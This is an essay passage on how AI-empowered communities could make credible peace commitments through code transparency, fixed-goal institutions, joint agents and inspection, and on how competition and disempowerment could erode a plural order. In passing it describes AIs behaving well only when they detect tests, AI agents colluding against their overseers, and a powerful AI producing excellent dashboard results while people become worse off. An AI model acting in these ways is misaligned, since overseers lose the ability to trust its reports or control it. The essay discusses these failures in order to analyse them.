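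These results are only moderately encouraging. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, because the agents came to rely on the history of play. Repetition may therefore have contributed as much to the cooperation as transparency did, and repetition doesn't deter a community that expects to win with one attack. The games also had only two players. Newer models would probably be better at reading code, but also at writing code that misleads.

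### Institutions that keep their goals

Reading a program shows what it will do if nobody changes it. But the fast community's promise matters most after year 12, when the community could rewrite its programs and the others could no longer stop it. For the promise to hold, the community therefore also needs goals that it will not later want to change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make such institutions possible. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. To support their claim, they have to explain how an institution could remember its goals, keep acting on them and survive attack.

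Remembering a promise is the easiest part of making it binding. An institution could store a whole AI mind that gives clear answers about new situations, whereas later readers can argue about what a written constitution means. Error correction can repair damaged data almost perfectly, even over billions of years. If the institution keeps copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

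Motivation is harder, because an AI that keeps learning may gradually change what it values. If engineers can store its goals separately from everything else it knows, they only have to protect that part. But an AI's values may be spread throughout its mind, as they seem to be in humans. In that case, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind for important decisions, brief them in different ways and let them vote. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of judging wrongly, the chance that most of 11 copies do is about one in two billion. But a vote doesn't help if all the copies make the same mistake, and shared mistakes are most likely to show up in new situations.

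Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a cautious institution could avoid situations that confuse its AI systems and, in the extreme case, could stop all progress in philosophy or technology. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to. They claim only that this is feasible, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the intended goals in the first place.

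A community could use these methods to bind itself to the compact without fixing anything else about its way of life. The institution could also let certain people change its goals while resisting changes from any other source. For example, the ten communities could build institutions that accept an amendment to the compact only if all ten approve it. This would make a badly written compact less dangerous, although a single community could block every correction.

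### An agent built by all of them

The communities could build one agent to carry out a merged set of values, instead of making ten separate promises. They would agree on its goals, write its code together and watch one another assemble the hardware. Then they would hand over their weapons and factories in small steps, so nobody gives up much before the others do.

An agent that merges communities' values in the obvious way, by maximising a weighted sum of their goals, can leave one community with nothing. Suppose two communities want the same stars for incompatible purposes, and each cares equally about every additional star. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, each star adds 0.6 to the sum when used for the first community's purpose and 0.4 when used for the second's, so the agent will give every star to the first community.

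A formula from bargaining theory avoids this. If x is the first community's share of the stars, the agent should maximise

x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4,

which is highest when x is 0.6. The weighted sum works much better when the communities want different things, such as life in the Milky Way and life in distant galaxies.

The communities also have to agree on the weights. In year 3, the fast community holds 18 per cent of all resources but can expect to hold nearly everything later, so it might demand a weight far above 18 per cent or refuse to merge. The other nine can offer it safety from attack in return, but only while they are strong enough to attack.

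### Is the code shown the code that runs?

Each of these methods fails if a community can show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. If the players also don't choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game without programs, so both sides defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

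If inspectors catch a swap with probability q, the result depends on what is at stake. With the usual payoffs, a community that swaps its program gets 5 if nobody notices. If the others do notice, they break the compact too and it gets 1, whereas honesty would have brought 3. Swapping doesn't pay if

5(1 − q) + q ≤ 3,

which means that q must be at least one-half. But if the undetected program would win a war worth 100, q must be at least 97/99, or about 98 per cent. Code reading with the accuracy that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured would probably be good enough for ordinary trade, but not for a promise never to attack.

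Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. They let eight fixed programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity the information removed. (Language models wrote most of the proofs for this study but did not play the games.) They also varied how sure a program had to be about its opponent before it cooperated:

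- When programs had to be 50 per cent sure, full cooperation became possible once information about behaviour removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty.
- When they had to be 80 per cent sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47 per cent. At 48 per cent, every simulated population reached full cooperation.
- Programs that demanded certainty needed complete transparency.

The exact thresholds depend on which programs are chosen and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Still, a community that could lose everything would presumably demand near certainty.

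Testing a program without reading it doesn't solve the problem, because the program might behave well only in situations that look like tests. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to current AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

The jointly built agent is the easiest to verify, because ten communities can check a program they are writing together more easily than they can understand a mind that a rival designed over centuries. An institution with permanent goals is the hardest, because it has to show both that its stored mind has the right goals and that this mind actually controls the institution.

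### Hidden systems and hardware inspection

Inspectors who perfectly verify a community's program learn only about that program. The AI that controls the community's known fleet may be honest while a second AI builds weapons inside a moon. Searching the first AI's memory for traces of the second might not help, because the community could have erased those traces or built the hidden site without the first AI's knowledge.

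Permanent goals don't remove this danger, since a few members of the community might have made the second system before the institution took over. A joint agent faces the same problem if the communities secretly keep some of their weapons. If each keeps a tenth, the agent is still much stronger than all the hidden forces together, but a single hidden site that doubles in strength every week could catch up in about six and a half weeks. The agent would therefore have to keep searching every territory.

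Inspectors also have to check the machines, because a chip can behave differently from its published design. The owner could make 50 copies of an important chip. Inspectors would pick 49 at random and take them apart, and the last one would go into service. If the owner had tampered with one of the 50, the inspectors would find it 98 per cent of the time, which just meets the requirement in the example of the war. This assumes that they can recognise tampering and that nobody changes the remaining chip afterwards.

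The inspectors could come from the other nine communities. Critch and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for human institutions, in which representatives of two institutions examine each other's policies, culture and staff and then sign a "cooperative affidavit". Each institution has already adopted a rule to cooperate if it has enough evidence that the other will, and the affidavit provides that evidence without being a contract or adding any enforcement.

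This model is attractive for the ten communities, but it depends on inspectors having access. An inspector who can open every computer in a community can also steal its designs or plant a fault, so communities have good reasons to keep inspectors out of their most important sites, which are also the best places to hide something.

Tennenholtz's model avoids these problems by assuming a shared computer that runs all the programs. He notes that this computer can be seen as a mediator, although it doesn't have to carry out the moves the programs choose. In a real federation, whoever controlled the computer could decide what information each program receives about the others. A corrupt operator could make a hostile program look friendly, or start a war by making a friendly one look hostile.

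### A singleton by consent

More credible promises could also help conspirators. Six communities could conquer the other four, but each of the six has to worry that its partners will turn on it next, and that fear helps protect the four. If the six can read each other's code and bind themselves to share the spoils, the fear disappears. Duclaux and colleagues have a similar concern about today's AI systems, and treat mutual cooperation in their experiments as a model of AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them.

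The order in which communities make promises therefore matters a lot. If all ten first bind themselves to the compact, no six of them can later promise each other to break it. If six promise each other to break it before all ten are bound, the other four may be unable to punish them, whatever their own programs contain.

When all ten successfully bind themselves, the result need not be a singleton. Each keeps its own forces and goals, and no central agency can override them. Bostrom's broadest definition might still count their shared commitment as a singleton, because it resembles a universal moral code, but no member would live under a stronger power. However, the commitment has to be nearly irreversible. If the members could easily dissolve it together, a majority might also find a way to dissolve it over the objections of the rest.

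Institutions with permanent goals can also exist without a singleton. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could faithfully pursue its goals until something outside stops it, and ten institutions could do this at once. They also count independent groups spreading through space until global coordination is no longer possible as a kind of lock-in. But their claim that an institution could last for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Such an institution would be a singleton, even though its founders agreed to it, because it would watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving its territory.

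An agent that the communities build jointly is the clearest case of a binding promise. Once it holds all the important weapons, they can't dissolve it, and it will act even if they disagree. They no longer need an outside enforcer, but only because they have created one themselves. Their consent makes it more legitimate, and its merged values may protect minorities better than a conqueror's would. But consent doesn't protect later generations, who never agreed to the merger, or anyone who discovers too late that the founders chose the wrong formula for merging their values.

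### Trade and the courts it needs

Even if nobody can verify a promise never to attack, smaller promises might keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this idea to humans and AI systems with conflicting goals. They argue that, by default, each side does best by trying to disable or destroy the other, because it expects the other to do the same. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have.

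Humans could then, for example, offer an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each bargain benefits both sides, and the value of all future bargains gives them a reason not to fight. If trade is worth 1 a year to a side with an annual discount factor of 0.95, peaceful trade is worth 20 in total, more than a one-time gain of 10 from war. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off would be less effective on its own, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it and would get nothing in return.

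They accept that a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other would not be credible. It would be too large for ordinary courts to enforce, and after a breach the side that was destroyed could not sue. They therefore propose small, enforceable contracts to make the large promise less necessary. But the small contracts still depend on courts that both sides obey.

Among ten roughly equal communities, the other members could provide such a court and refuse to trade with anyone who ignored it. The fast community is harder to bind this way, because it may eventually produce almost everything more cheaply than the others can. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value longer than many people think, partly because humans may remain better than AIs at certain tasks. If trade nevertheless came to be worth 0.2 a year instead of 1, its total value would be only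 4, which is less than the gain from war. A nightwatchman could still enforce the contracts, but it would then be the nightwatchman, rather than trade, that prevented war.

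## Whether slow competition wears down a plural order

Suppose all ten communities keep the compact. Nobody attacks or seizes land, and anyone may leave. The order could still fail, given enough time, if one member saves slightly more than the rest.

### A difference of one percentage point

Say that each community's resources yield 12 per cent a period. Nine communities spend 3 points of this on things they value for their own sake, such as art, play and care for people who produce nothing. They reinvest the rest and grow by 9 per cent. The tenth spends only 2 points and grows by 10 per cent. It holds half of everything when

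(1.10 / 1.09)^t = 9, or t = ln 9 / ln(1.10 / 1.09) ≈ 241 periods.

| Period | Thrifty community's share | Share of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 15% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 22% | 8.7% |
| 200 | 41% | 6.6% |
| 241 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 481 | 90% | 1.1% |

This is much slower than the runaway growth that ends in open conquest, but it is harder to object to, because the thrifty community never breaks a rule. The other nine might not even feel poorer, since by period 241 each has about a billion times its original resources and can support far more art than it could at the start.

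They may also take a long time to work out what is happening. If each community's growth varies randomly by about 5 points from one period to the next, the nine need roughly 110 periods of records before they can be fairly sure that the gap isn't due to luck. By then the thrifty community holds 23 per cent.

The nine can protect their shares by saving more. If each cuts its spending from 3 points to 2, the shares stop moving, but all nine now spend a third less on the things they value. The thrifty community can then cut to 1 point, and the others face the same choice again. In the end all ten might spend almost nothing on anything except growth, without any having gained much on the others.

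### What selection would favour

When some types of community or mind keep growing faster than others, selection can change what the survivors are like. Nick Bostrom described two ways this could go wrong in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, uploads (human minds running as software) replace more and more of their mental functions with standard modules that do the job better, until society is productive but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull work. Humans may enjoy art, humour and dancing partly because these once advertised health and talent, and future minds may have more efficient ways to advertise such qualities.

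Bostrom presents both only as possibilities. He thinks a civilisation could prevent them only by changing which traits selection favours, for example by taxing minds that only compete and subsidising those that live well. But a community that did this alone would fall behind its neighbours. He concludes that only a singleton could control such selection.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen. Its main historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farmers therefore became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or become farmers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers.

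Modern countries seem to have more freedom than that. Many survive despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive. But this freedom may not last. People today live far above subsistence, and population growth could use up that surplus once wealth per head stops rising. Technology also changes so quickly that no set of practices stays advantageous long enough to take over. If technology stops changing, selection will have much more time to eliminate less competitive practices.

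Assadi names three things that could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If nothing else can stop it, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. For example, if each has a 50 per cent chance of being missing, given that the ones before it are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent.

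Compared with this list, Bostrom's conclusion is less restrictive than it sounds, because his broad definition of a singleton would also cover many cases of strong coordination. For example, the ten communities could levy about 0.8 per cent of the thrifty community's resources each period and divide it among the other nine, and all ten would then grow by 9.1 per cent. The nine could easily enforce this levy while the thrifty community is still small, without any supreme power above them.

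But the levy discourages saving, which is a serious flaw. If it always equalises growth, each of the ten communities keeps only a tenth of anything extra it saves and can live off what the others save. All ten would then fall behind any outsider that saved more.

### Growth that stops at the border

The best reply to the argument from selection is that thrift doesn't enable a community to take a neighbour's territory if the compact assigns that territory to the neighbour and the neighbour can defend it. The thrifty community can grow only until it has used everything inside its own border.

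Suppose each community may use only a tenth of the star's resources, enough to grow to a billion times its original size. The thrifty community reaches this limit after about 217 periods, and the others about 23 periods later. All ten then hold 10 per cent again. If they had drawn on a common pool instead, it would have run out after about 234 periods, and the thrifty community would have kept almost half of it permanently.

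Borders don't remove the danger during the growth period. In period 217, the thrifty community holds 45 per cent of all resources. The other nine hold more in total, but unless they defend one another, each must be able to hold out against an attacker more than seven times its size.

Assadi gives a historical case of protection like this. The sea protected the way of life of the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, until farming peoples had ships good enough to reach them. A border that relies on technology can fail in the same way, and Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence.

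Communities could also compete hard until they are safe and then return to pursuing what they value, though competition may change what they value. After 217 periods of rewarding its members for saving, the thrifty community might have no members left who want to do anything but save.

The reply also assumes that territory isn't for sale. The compact's second rule forbids seizing land but says nothing about buying it, so a rich community could acquire its neighbours' territory through perfectly legal purchases and unpaid loans. The communities could close this gap by banning such sales. Other resources are harder to keep behind a border:

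- *Unclaimed space.* Stars that the compact hasn't assigned go to whoever gets there first, and a community that saves more can launch more probes.
- *Influence.* A community with 45 per cent of all resources could pay for most of the inspectorate, fund friendly politicians elsewhere and win changes to the compact.
- *Migrants.* If populations start out equal and 1 per cent of the other nine communities' residents move to the tenth in each generation, it has more than half of everyone after 59 generations.
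- *Ideas.* They cost almost nothing to copy, and a way of life can spread to every community without any change on the map.

It isn't obvious that the communities should prevent all of this. A community that attracts migrants because life there is good is winning in the way MacAskill hoped, which is very different from winning by neglecting everything except growth. The two become harder to tell apart if a rich community can use AI to persuade people that they want to come.

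### Can modest AI systems keep up?

The same argument applies to the AI systems that might run these communities. In their October 2025 call, plex and Audrey Tang discussed whether bounded systems, such as Tang's local stewards, could survive alongside AIs with no limit on their scope or ambitions. According to the transcript on the EA Forum, plex thinks bounded systems are unstable because a fairly powerful mind with some control over its own development will tend to become more capable and influential, and strong agents will come to dominate the mix of weak and strong ones.

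Tang hoped that investors would come to see bounded systems as the better investment and unbounded ones as irresponsible, like the refrigerant Freon, which damaged the ozone layer. plex replied that unbounded systems would earn much more. Companies could give up Freon because they had reasonably good replacements and were under enough pressure, but nobody has ever held back a technology as important to the economy and military strategy as AI.

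Tang objected that the replacements weren't ready when governments set a firm deadline under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. The deadline forced companies to invest in alternatives that were not yet economical at scale. Tang seems right about the order of events, which is a good reason to demand bounded AI before it becomes competitive. But the case offers little evidence about whether anyone would accept slower growth forever. In the example of the thrifty community, a disadvantage of one point a period was enough to lose most of the total.

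Freon also escapes into air that anyone can sample, whereas plex expects AI violations to be much easier to hide. Systems can be more or less bounded, and each small step towards a less bounded system helps its owner win. plex thinks that finding out how far someone has gone is much harder than concealing it. People will hand over one decision after another because it is convenient and profitable, so nobody needs to plan a takeover. plex thinks the process might take only a few years.

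A contest that Assadi describes gives some support to the claim about hiding. In 2015, programmers competed to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked legitimate to expert readers but could be made to accept fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A stricter programming language might have prevented this trick. The contest shows that a flaw can be hidden in a short program, though it doesn't measure how much effort it takes to find one.

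Tang also argued that stopping defectors becomes almost trivial if defence is much easier than attack. If it isn't, Tang suggested, communities that can defend themselves could establish the norm first, and the larger players could then enforce it against those with dangerous offensive technology. Tang and plex disagreed about how many large players have to take part. plex thought a single large defector might be enough to make the whole effort fail.

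Tang suggested making gradual change visible with public dashboards that track things like political polarisation, locally and across regions. plex agreed that these could give people more time, but expected a powerful enough AI to produce excellent results on the dashboards while people became worse off in ways nobody had thought to measure. The extra time might also be short if more capable systems arrive quickly.

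More broadly, Tang proposed nested local governance, arguing that moral questions are much easier when they concern only a small group. plex found this plausible but worried about something like a cancer, where every step looks good to the people nearby but the whole system goes badly wrong. In the ten communities, each decision to save slightly more could look sensible to the community making it, so local judgment alone wouldn't stop the race to save.

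Tang later gave another reason for hope, which is that a slower community can shape a faster one. The example comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argued that farmers and wheat domesticated each other. The comparison is not very reassuring, because although wheat spread across the world, farmers also bred it to suit themselves, and most of it can no longer scatter its own seeds. Humans in wheat's position might be numerous and well looked after without having much say in what they become.

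The two disagreed less by the end. They agreed that a well-coordinated humanity might discover that the next step in AI was unsafe and decide not to take it, which plex called a win, though a very ambitious one. In a closing note in the SayIt transcript, plex still expected that a good future with powerful AIs would need a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability. But plex endorsed Tang's work on coordination as among the most useful approaches, because it could help humanity find such a theory or a way to do without one.

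### Losing influence at home

Borders that protect communities from each other do little for residents whose own community no longer needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

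If AI does this work better, firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. A government funded by taxes on AI companies may, like one funded by oil, have less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could also change, because ideas that ruined the people who held them used to die out with those people, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas whatever happens to humans.

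Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The nine slower communities, which become a billion times richer but lose half their share, suffer something like relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy can move the problem elsewhere. If citizens live on payments from the state, they depend on it while it no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, since every system might do what its owner asked while society as a whole drifts away from what people want.

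This also weakens the compact's third rule. A ruler who loses taxpayers and soldiers when people emigrate has a reason to treat them well, but that reason disappears if machines do everything. But a ruler who doesn't need people also has less reason to stop them from leaving.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while humans lose power. But a society whose institutions are failing might also lose the ability to build better AI, or its citizens might react while they still have some power. On the second possibility, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make a coordinated response harder.

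The gradual disempowerment argument also relies heavily on rivals being ready to displace anyone who holds back. A community with secure territory could keep humans in charge, even if that made it less efficient, because no neighbour could take its place. It would still have to restrain its own firms and officials, but it could do that by law without asking the other nine. Secure borders would therefore weaken the argument considerably, though they wouldn't protect a community that chose to hand over control for convenience.

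### Closing the border to ideas

A culture can spread by persuasion even into communities whose territory is secure. Ramsahoye describes "runaway replicators", sets of ideas that take over every community because they are good at spreading, even if nobody intends this. AI could also help a powerful state tailor its propaganda to each person's psychological weaknesses.

Mountains and seas once gave some protection to groups such as Tibetan Buddhists in the Himalayas and the people of North Sentinel Island. Isolation also protected cruel customs, and Ramsahoye mentions the burning of widows in India, which the British East India Company banned. A community that rebuilds such barriers with technology faces Aggarwal's symmetry problem, because the barriers that block outside culture also trap its residents.

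A frightened community could make the shield strict enough to keep everyone out, since migrants carry ideas and might be foreign agents. Ramsahoye also considers states that design their members' minds so that nobody wants to leave. Such a state could keep its borders open and obey the compact's third rule to the letter.

The symmetry is only partial. A community could filter what comes in while letting anyone out, and the federation could require each member to accept some newcomers or set aside territory for people who want to found a new community. It could also guarantee every resident a private channel to learn about life elsewhere, since people can't choose an alternative they have never heard of. That channel would be a weak point in the shield, and the temptation to close it will grow as hostile messages become more persuasive.

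For this reason, Ramsahoye wants defences against manipulation to be reliably stronger than the means of manipulation. If they aren't, according to the article, a federation can't merely contain cultures that seek to convert everyone, and may have to exclude or even eliminate them. The ten communities would then have to break their own first rule to stop a culture that had spread without attacking anyone.

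## What happens to communities that do not join

The compact's first rule forbids a community from attacking "another", but the ten members could dispute whether that includes an outsider. The second rule protects only territory that the compact assigns to someone, and the founders may have assigned none to the eleventh community because it never signed. In that case, if the first rule covers only members, the ten could take all its land and still claim to have complied with the compact.

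How they should treat it depends a lot on what kind of outsider it is:

- It wants only to be left alone.
- It is peaceful towards its neighbours but abuses its own residents or stops them from leaving.
- It intends to expand.
- It is harmless but can't prove it.

The ten members of the compact can leave an outsider alone, refuse to trade with it, contain it by turning back its ships and probes, inspect it, or compel it to keep the compact. They may have to choose before they know what the outsider intends, because a community planning a conquest has good reason to look like one that only wants to live in peace.

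### A community that wants to be left alone

Suppose the eleventh community is a religious order that forbids alliances with unbelievers. It stays on its own moon, threatens nobody and treats its residents well. Forcing it to join would gain the ten that signed almost nothing, and a trade ban would put little pressure on people who chose isolation. Containing or inspecting it would waste effort if the ten know that it is peaceful, so they should probably leave it alone.

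Even that takes some care, because the ten could imprison the order without touching it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a rich enemy who traps a man by buying all the land around him. Buying a right of way beforehand wouldn't guarantee the man an exit, because an enemy who owns enough land can also surround the place it leads to. If the ten hold all the other territory around the star, they should leave the order a corridor to open space.

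The religious order will also have occasional disputes with its neighbours. Suppose its priests convict a visiting trader of theft on the evidence of a vision. The trader's home community will want to stop the punishment, but the order never accepted any court except its own.

### Nozick on people who refuse to join

Nozick imagines a few independents who live among the clients of a dominant protection agency and enforce their own rights against everyone. He thinks this could have happened if Native Americans had not been driven off their land and some of them had declined to join the settlers' society.

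The agency's clients could keep independents off their property, which would leave a territory full of holes, like Swiss cheese. That fails if the independents have weapons that reach across the boundaries. The agency could also let them punish whomever they like and check afterwards whether they were right, but by then an innocent client may be dead. Nozick therefore asks whether it may stop them in advance, and argues that it may:

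1. Punishing an innocent person violates that person's rights. So nobody may punish without first finding out, by the best feasible means, whether the accused is guilty.
2. Anyone may stop or punish a person who ignores this, for example by consulting tea leaves.
3. Clients let their agency do this for them. It publishes a list of procedures it accepts and punishes anyone who uses a different one on a client, even if the client was guilty.

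The ban prevents the independents from threatening to punish a client who robs them, even though they might never have harmed an innocent person. Nozick answers with the principle of compensation, which requires people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety to compensate those the ban disadvantages.

His example is a driver with epilepsy. Other people may forbid him to drive, but he might never have had an accident, and it is hard to live without a car where everyone else has one. So they must help to pay for his taxis, but only the amount by which taxis cost more than a car would have. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on a stranger, or to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but can make a profit in other ways, because the ban leaves neither worse off than people normally are.

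The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them against the agency's own clients. Poor independents pay no more for this than they used to spend on protecting themselves. Nozick doesn't expect many clients to leave the agency to get the same deal, because it offers no protection against other independents.

This would mean that the ten communities may forbid the religious order to punish their residents by its own methods, but must then open their courts to it and punish any member that wrongs it. This seems fairly attractive, because it protects outsiders without requiring them to join and stops members from wronging them with impunity.

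Nozick's theory has more trouble with small risks that become serious only when many outsiders each impose one. Nozick says no association, however dominant, has the right to choose which outsiders must stop, since a group has no rights its members lack. The outsiders could agree on limits among themselves, but each would do better if the others held back and it did not. A strict follower of Nozick would therefore find it hard to accept the case for a nightwatchman, which rests largely on adding up such risks.

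### Objections to forbidding and compensating

Nozick raises the objection that if the agency has a right to forbid the activity, it owes nothing, and if it has no such right, it should stop forbidding it. He replies that the agency may have a right to forbid the activity only if it compensates the people it restricts. This reply is coherent, but he admits that he isn't completely comfortable with a principle whose details he hasn't worked out.

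A more serious objection is that the agency judges its own case. Nozick expects it to think badly of everyone else's procedures, including procedures identical to its own. The religious order may believe that the ten communities' court is the unreliable one, and the order has the same right to resist that court as the ten have to resist its priests. The ten prevail only because they are stronger. A panel with judges from both sides would reduce this problem, if the order were willing to take part.

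The economist Murray Rothbard asked in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (1977) how anyone could compensate a committed anarchist for the arrival of a state. A religious order might feel the same way about being protected by a court it considers ungodly. Nozick's principle of compensation works better for outsiders who dislike the price of membership than for those who object to membership itself.

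Critics have also doubted that Nozick's story leaves any independents to compensate. Mises Wire points out that if people keep moving to the agency that wins most conflicts, everyone should end up as its client, yet the argument for a minimal state depends on a substantial number staying outside. The process therefore has to stop at an arbitrary point. This objection matters less for the eleventh community, which stays outside because it has its own territory and beliefs.

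### Peaceful abroad, cruel at home

Suppose the eleventh community never threatens its neighbours but keeps a third of its residents as slaves. It has broken no promise, because it never accepted the rule that residents may leave.

John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) sets out principles of foreign policy for liberal societies. Rawls thinks they should accept some illiberal societies as equals. He calls a society "decent" if it has no aggressive aims, respects basic human rights, and has a legal system that serves a shared idea of justice and consults every group. His invented example is Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office but other religions are free to worship. Rawls thinks liberal societies shouldn't use sanctions to make Kazanistan more liberal, but he says a society with this kind of religious inequality must allow people to emigrate and help them do so.

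In Rawls's account, outlaw states refuse to comply with the common principles, for instance by going to war whenever it might serve their interests or by violating urgent human rights such as freedom from slavery. In a footnote, he imagines a developed society like the Aztecs that is harmless to others but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He thinks outsiders should first make clear that the society can't take part in trade and other cooperation while it does this. If sanctions fail and the abuses are terrible enough, he accepts the use of force.

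Chandran Kukathas goes much further in tolerating such groups. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a sea with many islands, none of which may impose its standards on the others. His basic principle is freedom of association, and its counterpart is the freedom to leave. He would allow a group to be strict, unequal and sometimes harsh as long as its members can leave. He accepts that bad things will happen in some groups, but he thinks a central power strong enough to correct them would be more dangerous, since it can be wrong too and its mistakes would affect everyone.

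Rawls and Kukathas differ on which communities they would tolerate. Rawls could not accept a community that practises human sacrifice, even if its residents were free to leave and the victims had stayed out of devotion. On Kukathas's view, outsiders have much less reason to interfere with such a community. Both would object to a community that treats its residents gently but never lets them leave.

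Ramsahoye also tolerates regimes only if their people can leave, and allows non-violent intervention against those that trap them. Nozick allows an agency to help an unwilling victim even if neither side is a client, but not to protect people from arrangements they have accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later wrote that respect for a set of negative rights is the only part of ethics any society should coercively demand. Slavery violates such rights anywhere, but this doesn't settle who should pay to rescue enslaved people or how many bystanders may die in the rescue.

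Leaving a slaveholding community alone abandons the slaves, and forcing it to change may be impossible if defence is much easier than attack. A trade ban is useful only if the rulers need something from outside, and they may pass any shortages on to the slaves. Containment could be the worst choice, because a blockade that turns back every ship would also keep refugees from escaping. Inspectors could at least find out who wants to leave, if they can speak to residents in private.

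The ten could also offer asylum, with transport and land for anyone who leaves. This respects the eleventh community's independence and would quickly empty a bad community if its members were free to leave, but it would not help people who are prevented from leaving.

### Residents who never agreed

A right to leave is supposed to show that those who stay have consented. This works fairly well for adults who knew what they were joining. Nozick notes that "don't join" is a much better answer to a complaint than "leave", because people who have spent much of their lives somewhere have friends and roots there. He suggests that people who join a community could get a contract that compensates them if the community later changes, and could use the money to move away.

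Children never sign such a contract. If a community's population doubles ten times, its founders make up less than 0.1 per cent of it, even if none of them has died, and almost everyone lives under rules that somebody else accepted. Nozick sees a similar problem in a proposal by Charles Fried, under which people would let one another impose ordinary risks of death, such as those of driving. Adults may impose the same risks in return, but a child who dies in an accident never gets this benefit.

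Susan Moller Okin argued in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that a formal right to leave often helps least the people who need it most. Many traditional groups give girls less schooling, marry them off early and teach them that a good woman stays. By the time a woman could leave, she may have no way to earn a living and be unable to imagine another life. If Okin is right, Kukathas's condition should be strengthened so that every young adult in the eleventh community gets some education, a private conversation with an outsider and free passage to somewhere else. But a community that lives by a strict religion might regard these measures as an attack.

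Digital minds make consent harder to interpret. They could travel as data, so leaving might be much easier for them than for humans. But their hosts control the machines they run on and can pause them, delete them or keep a copy. If a community sends one copy of an unhappy mind to freedom and keeps running the other, a resident has left, but no one still there is better off.

A community can also build minds that want to stay. Kukathas relies on people's willingness to accept an authority, but that willingness is weak evidence of consent if the authority programmed it into them. Human upbringing also shapes desires, though never as precisely. Inspectors couldn't rely on looking for misery either, because it may be unclear whether a given program feels anything. A federation could ask outsiders not to create minds that are unable to object, but it would have to inspect their computers to check.

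### A community that means to expand

Nozick uses the term "imperialistic utopians" for people who want to force everyone into one way of life, and he expects them to oppose his framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. If the eleventh community has such aims, leaving it alone is safe only while the ten can defend themselves. A trade ban slows it if it needs their materials or designs. An inspection can reveal when ordinary growth turns into preparation for war, though a community with something to hide will probably refuse to be inspected.

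For the ten, containing an expansionist is harder than protecting themselves, which only requires holding their own territory. To contain it, they have to stop every probe it launches towards unclaimed stars, because a single one that gets through could found a power beyond their reach.

Compulsion works best while the community is still weak, but at that stage the community may have done nothing wrong. Nozick argues against prohibiting people from growing stronger merely because this would make a later crime easier. They may have good reasons to grow stronger, such as self-defence, and the crime depends on a decision they haven't made yet. He considers the objection that others might be unable to resist once that decision is made, and says only that it is "not absurd" to hold that the others must still abstain from intervening earlier. He makes an exception for a step that someone takes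 as a planned prelude to a crime.

This rule is reasonable when the victims can recover from a first attack. It is much harder to accept if the eleventh community would already have a decisive strategic advantage by the time of the later decision. Even then, the ten can look for evidence of a plan that would meet the exception. If fear of an outsider's size were enough to justify an attack, it would also justify attacking the fastest-growing member.

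Ramsahoye proposes excluding or even eliminating expansionist cultures that a federation's defences can't contain, but the proposal needs a much clearer trigger. A culture's promise to stay within its borders proves little, because it may promise this only to avoid being excluded or eliminated. A wish to expand is too broad a test, since many peaceful religions would also like to convert everyone. "Elimination" is also unclear, and could mean anything from blocking broadcasts to killing people. The ten would at least have to distinguish persuasion that people can refuse from techniques that bypass their judgment.

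None of these responses would stop the heavily armed outsider that Tang and plex discussed, which nobody can punish. Tang called it an "ironclad".

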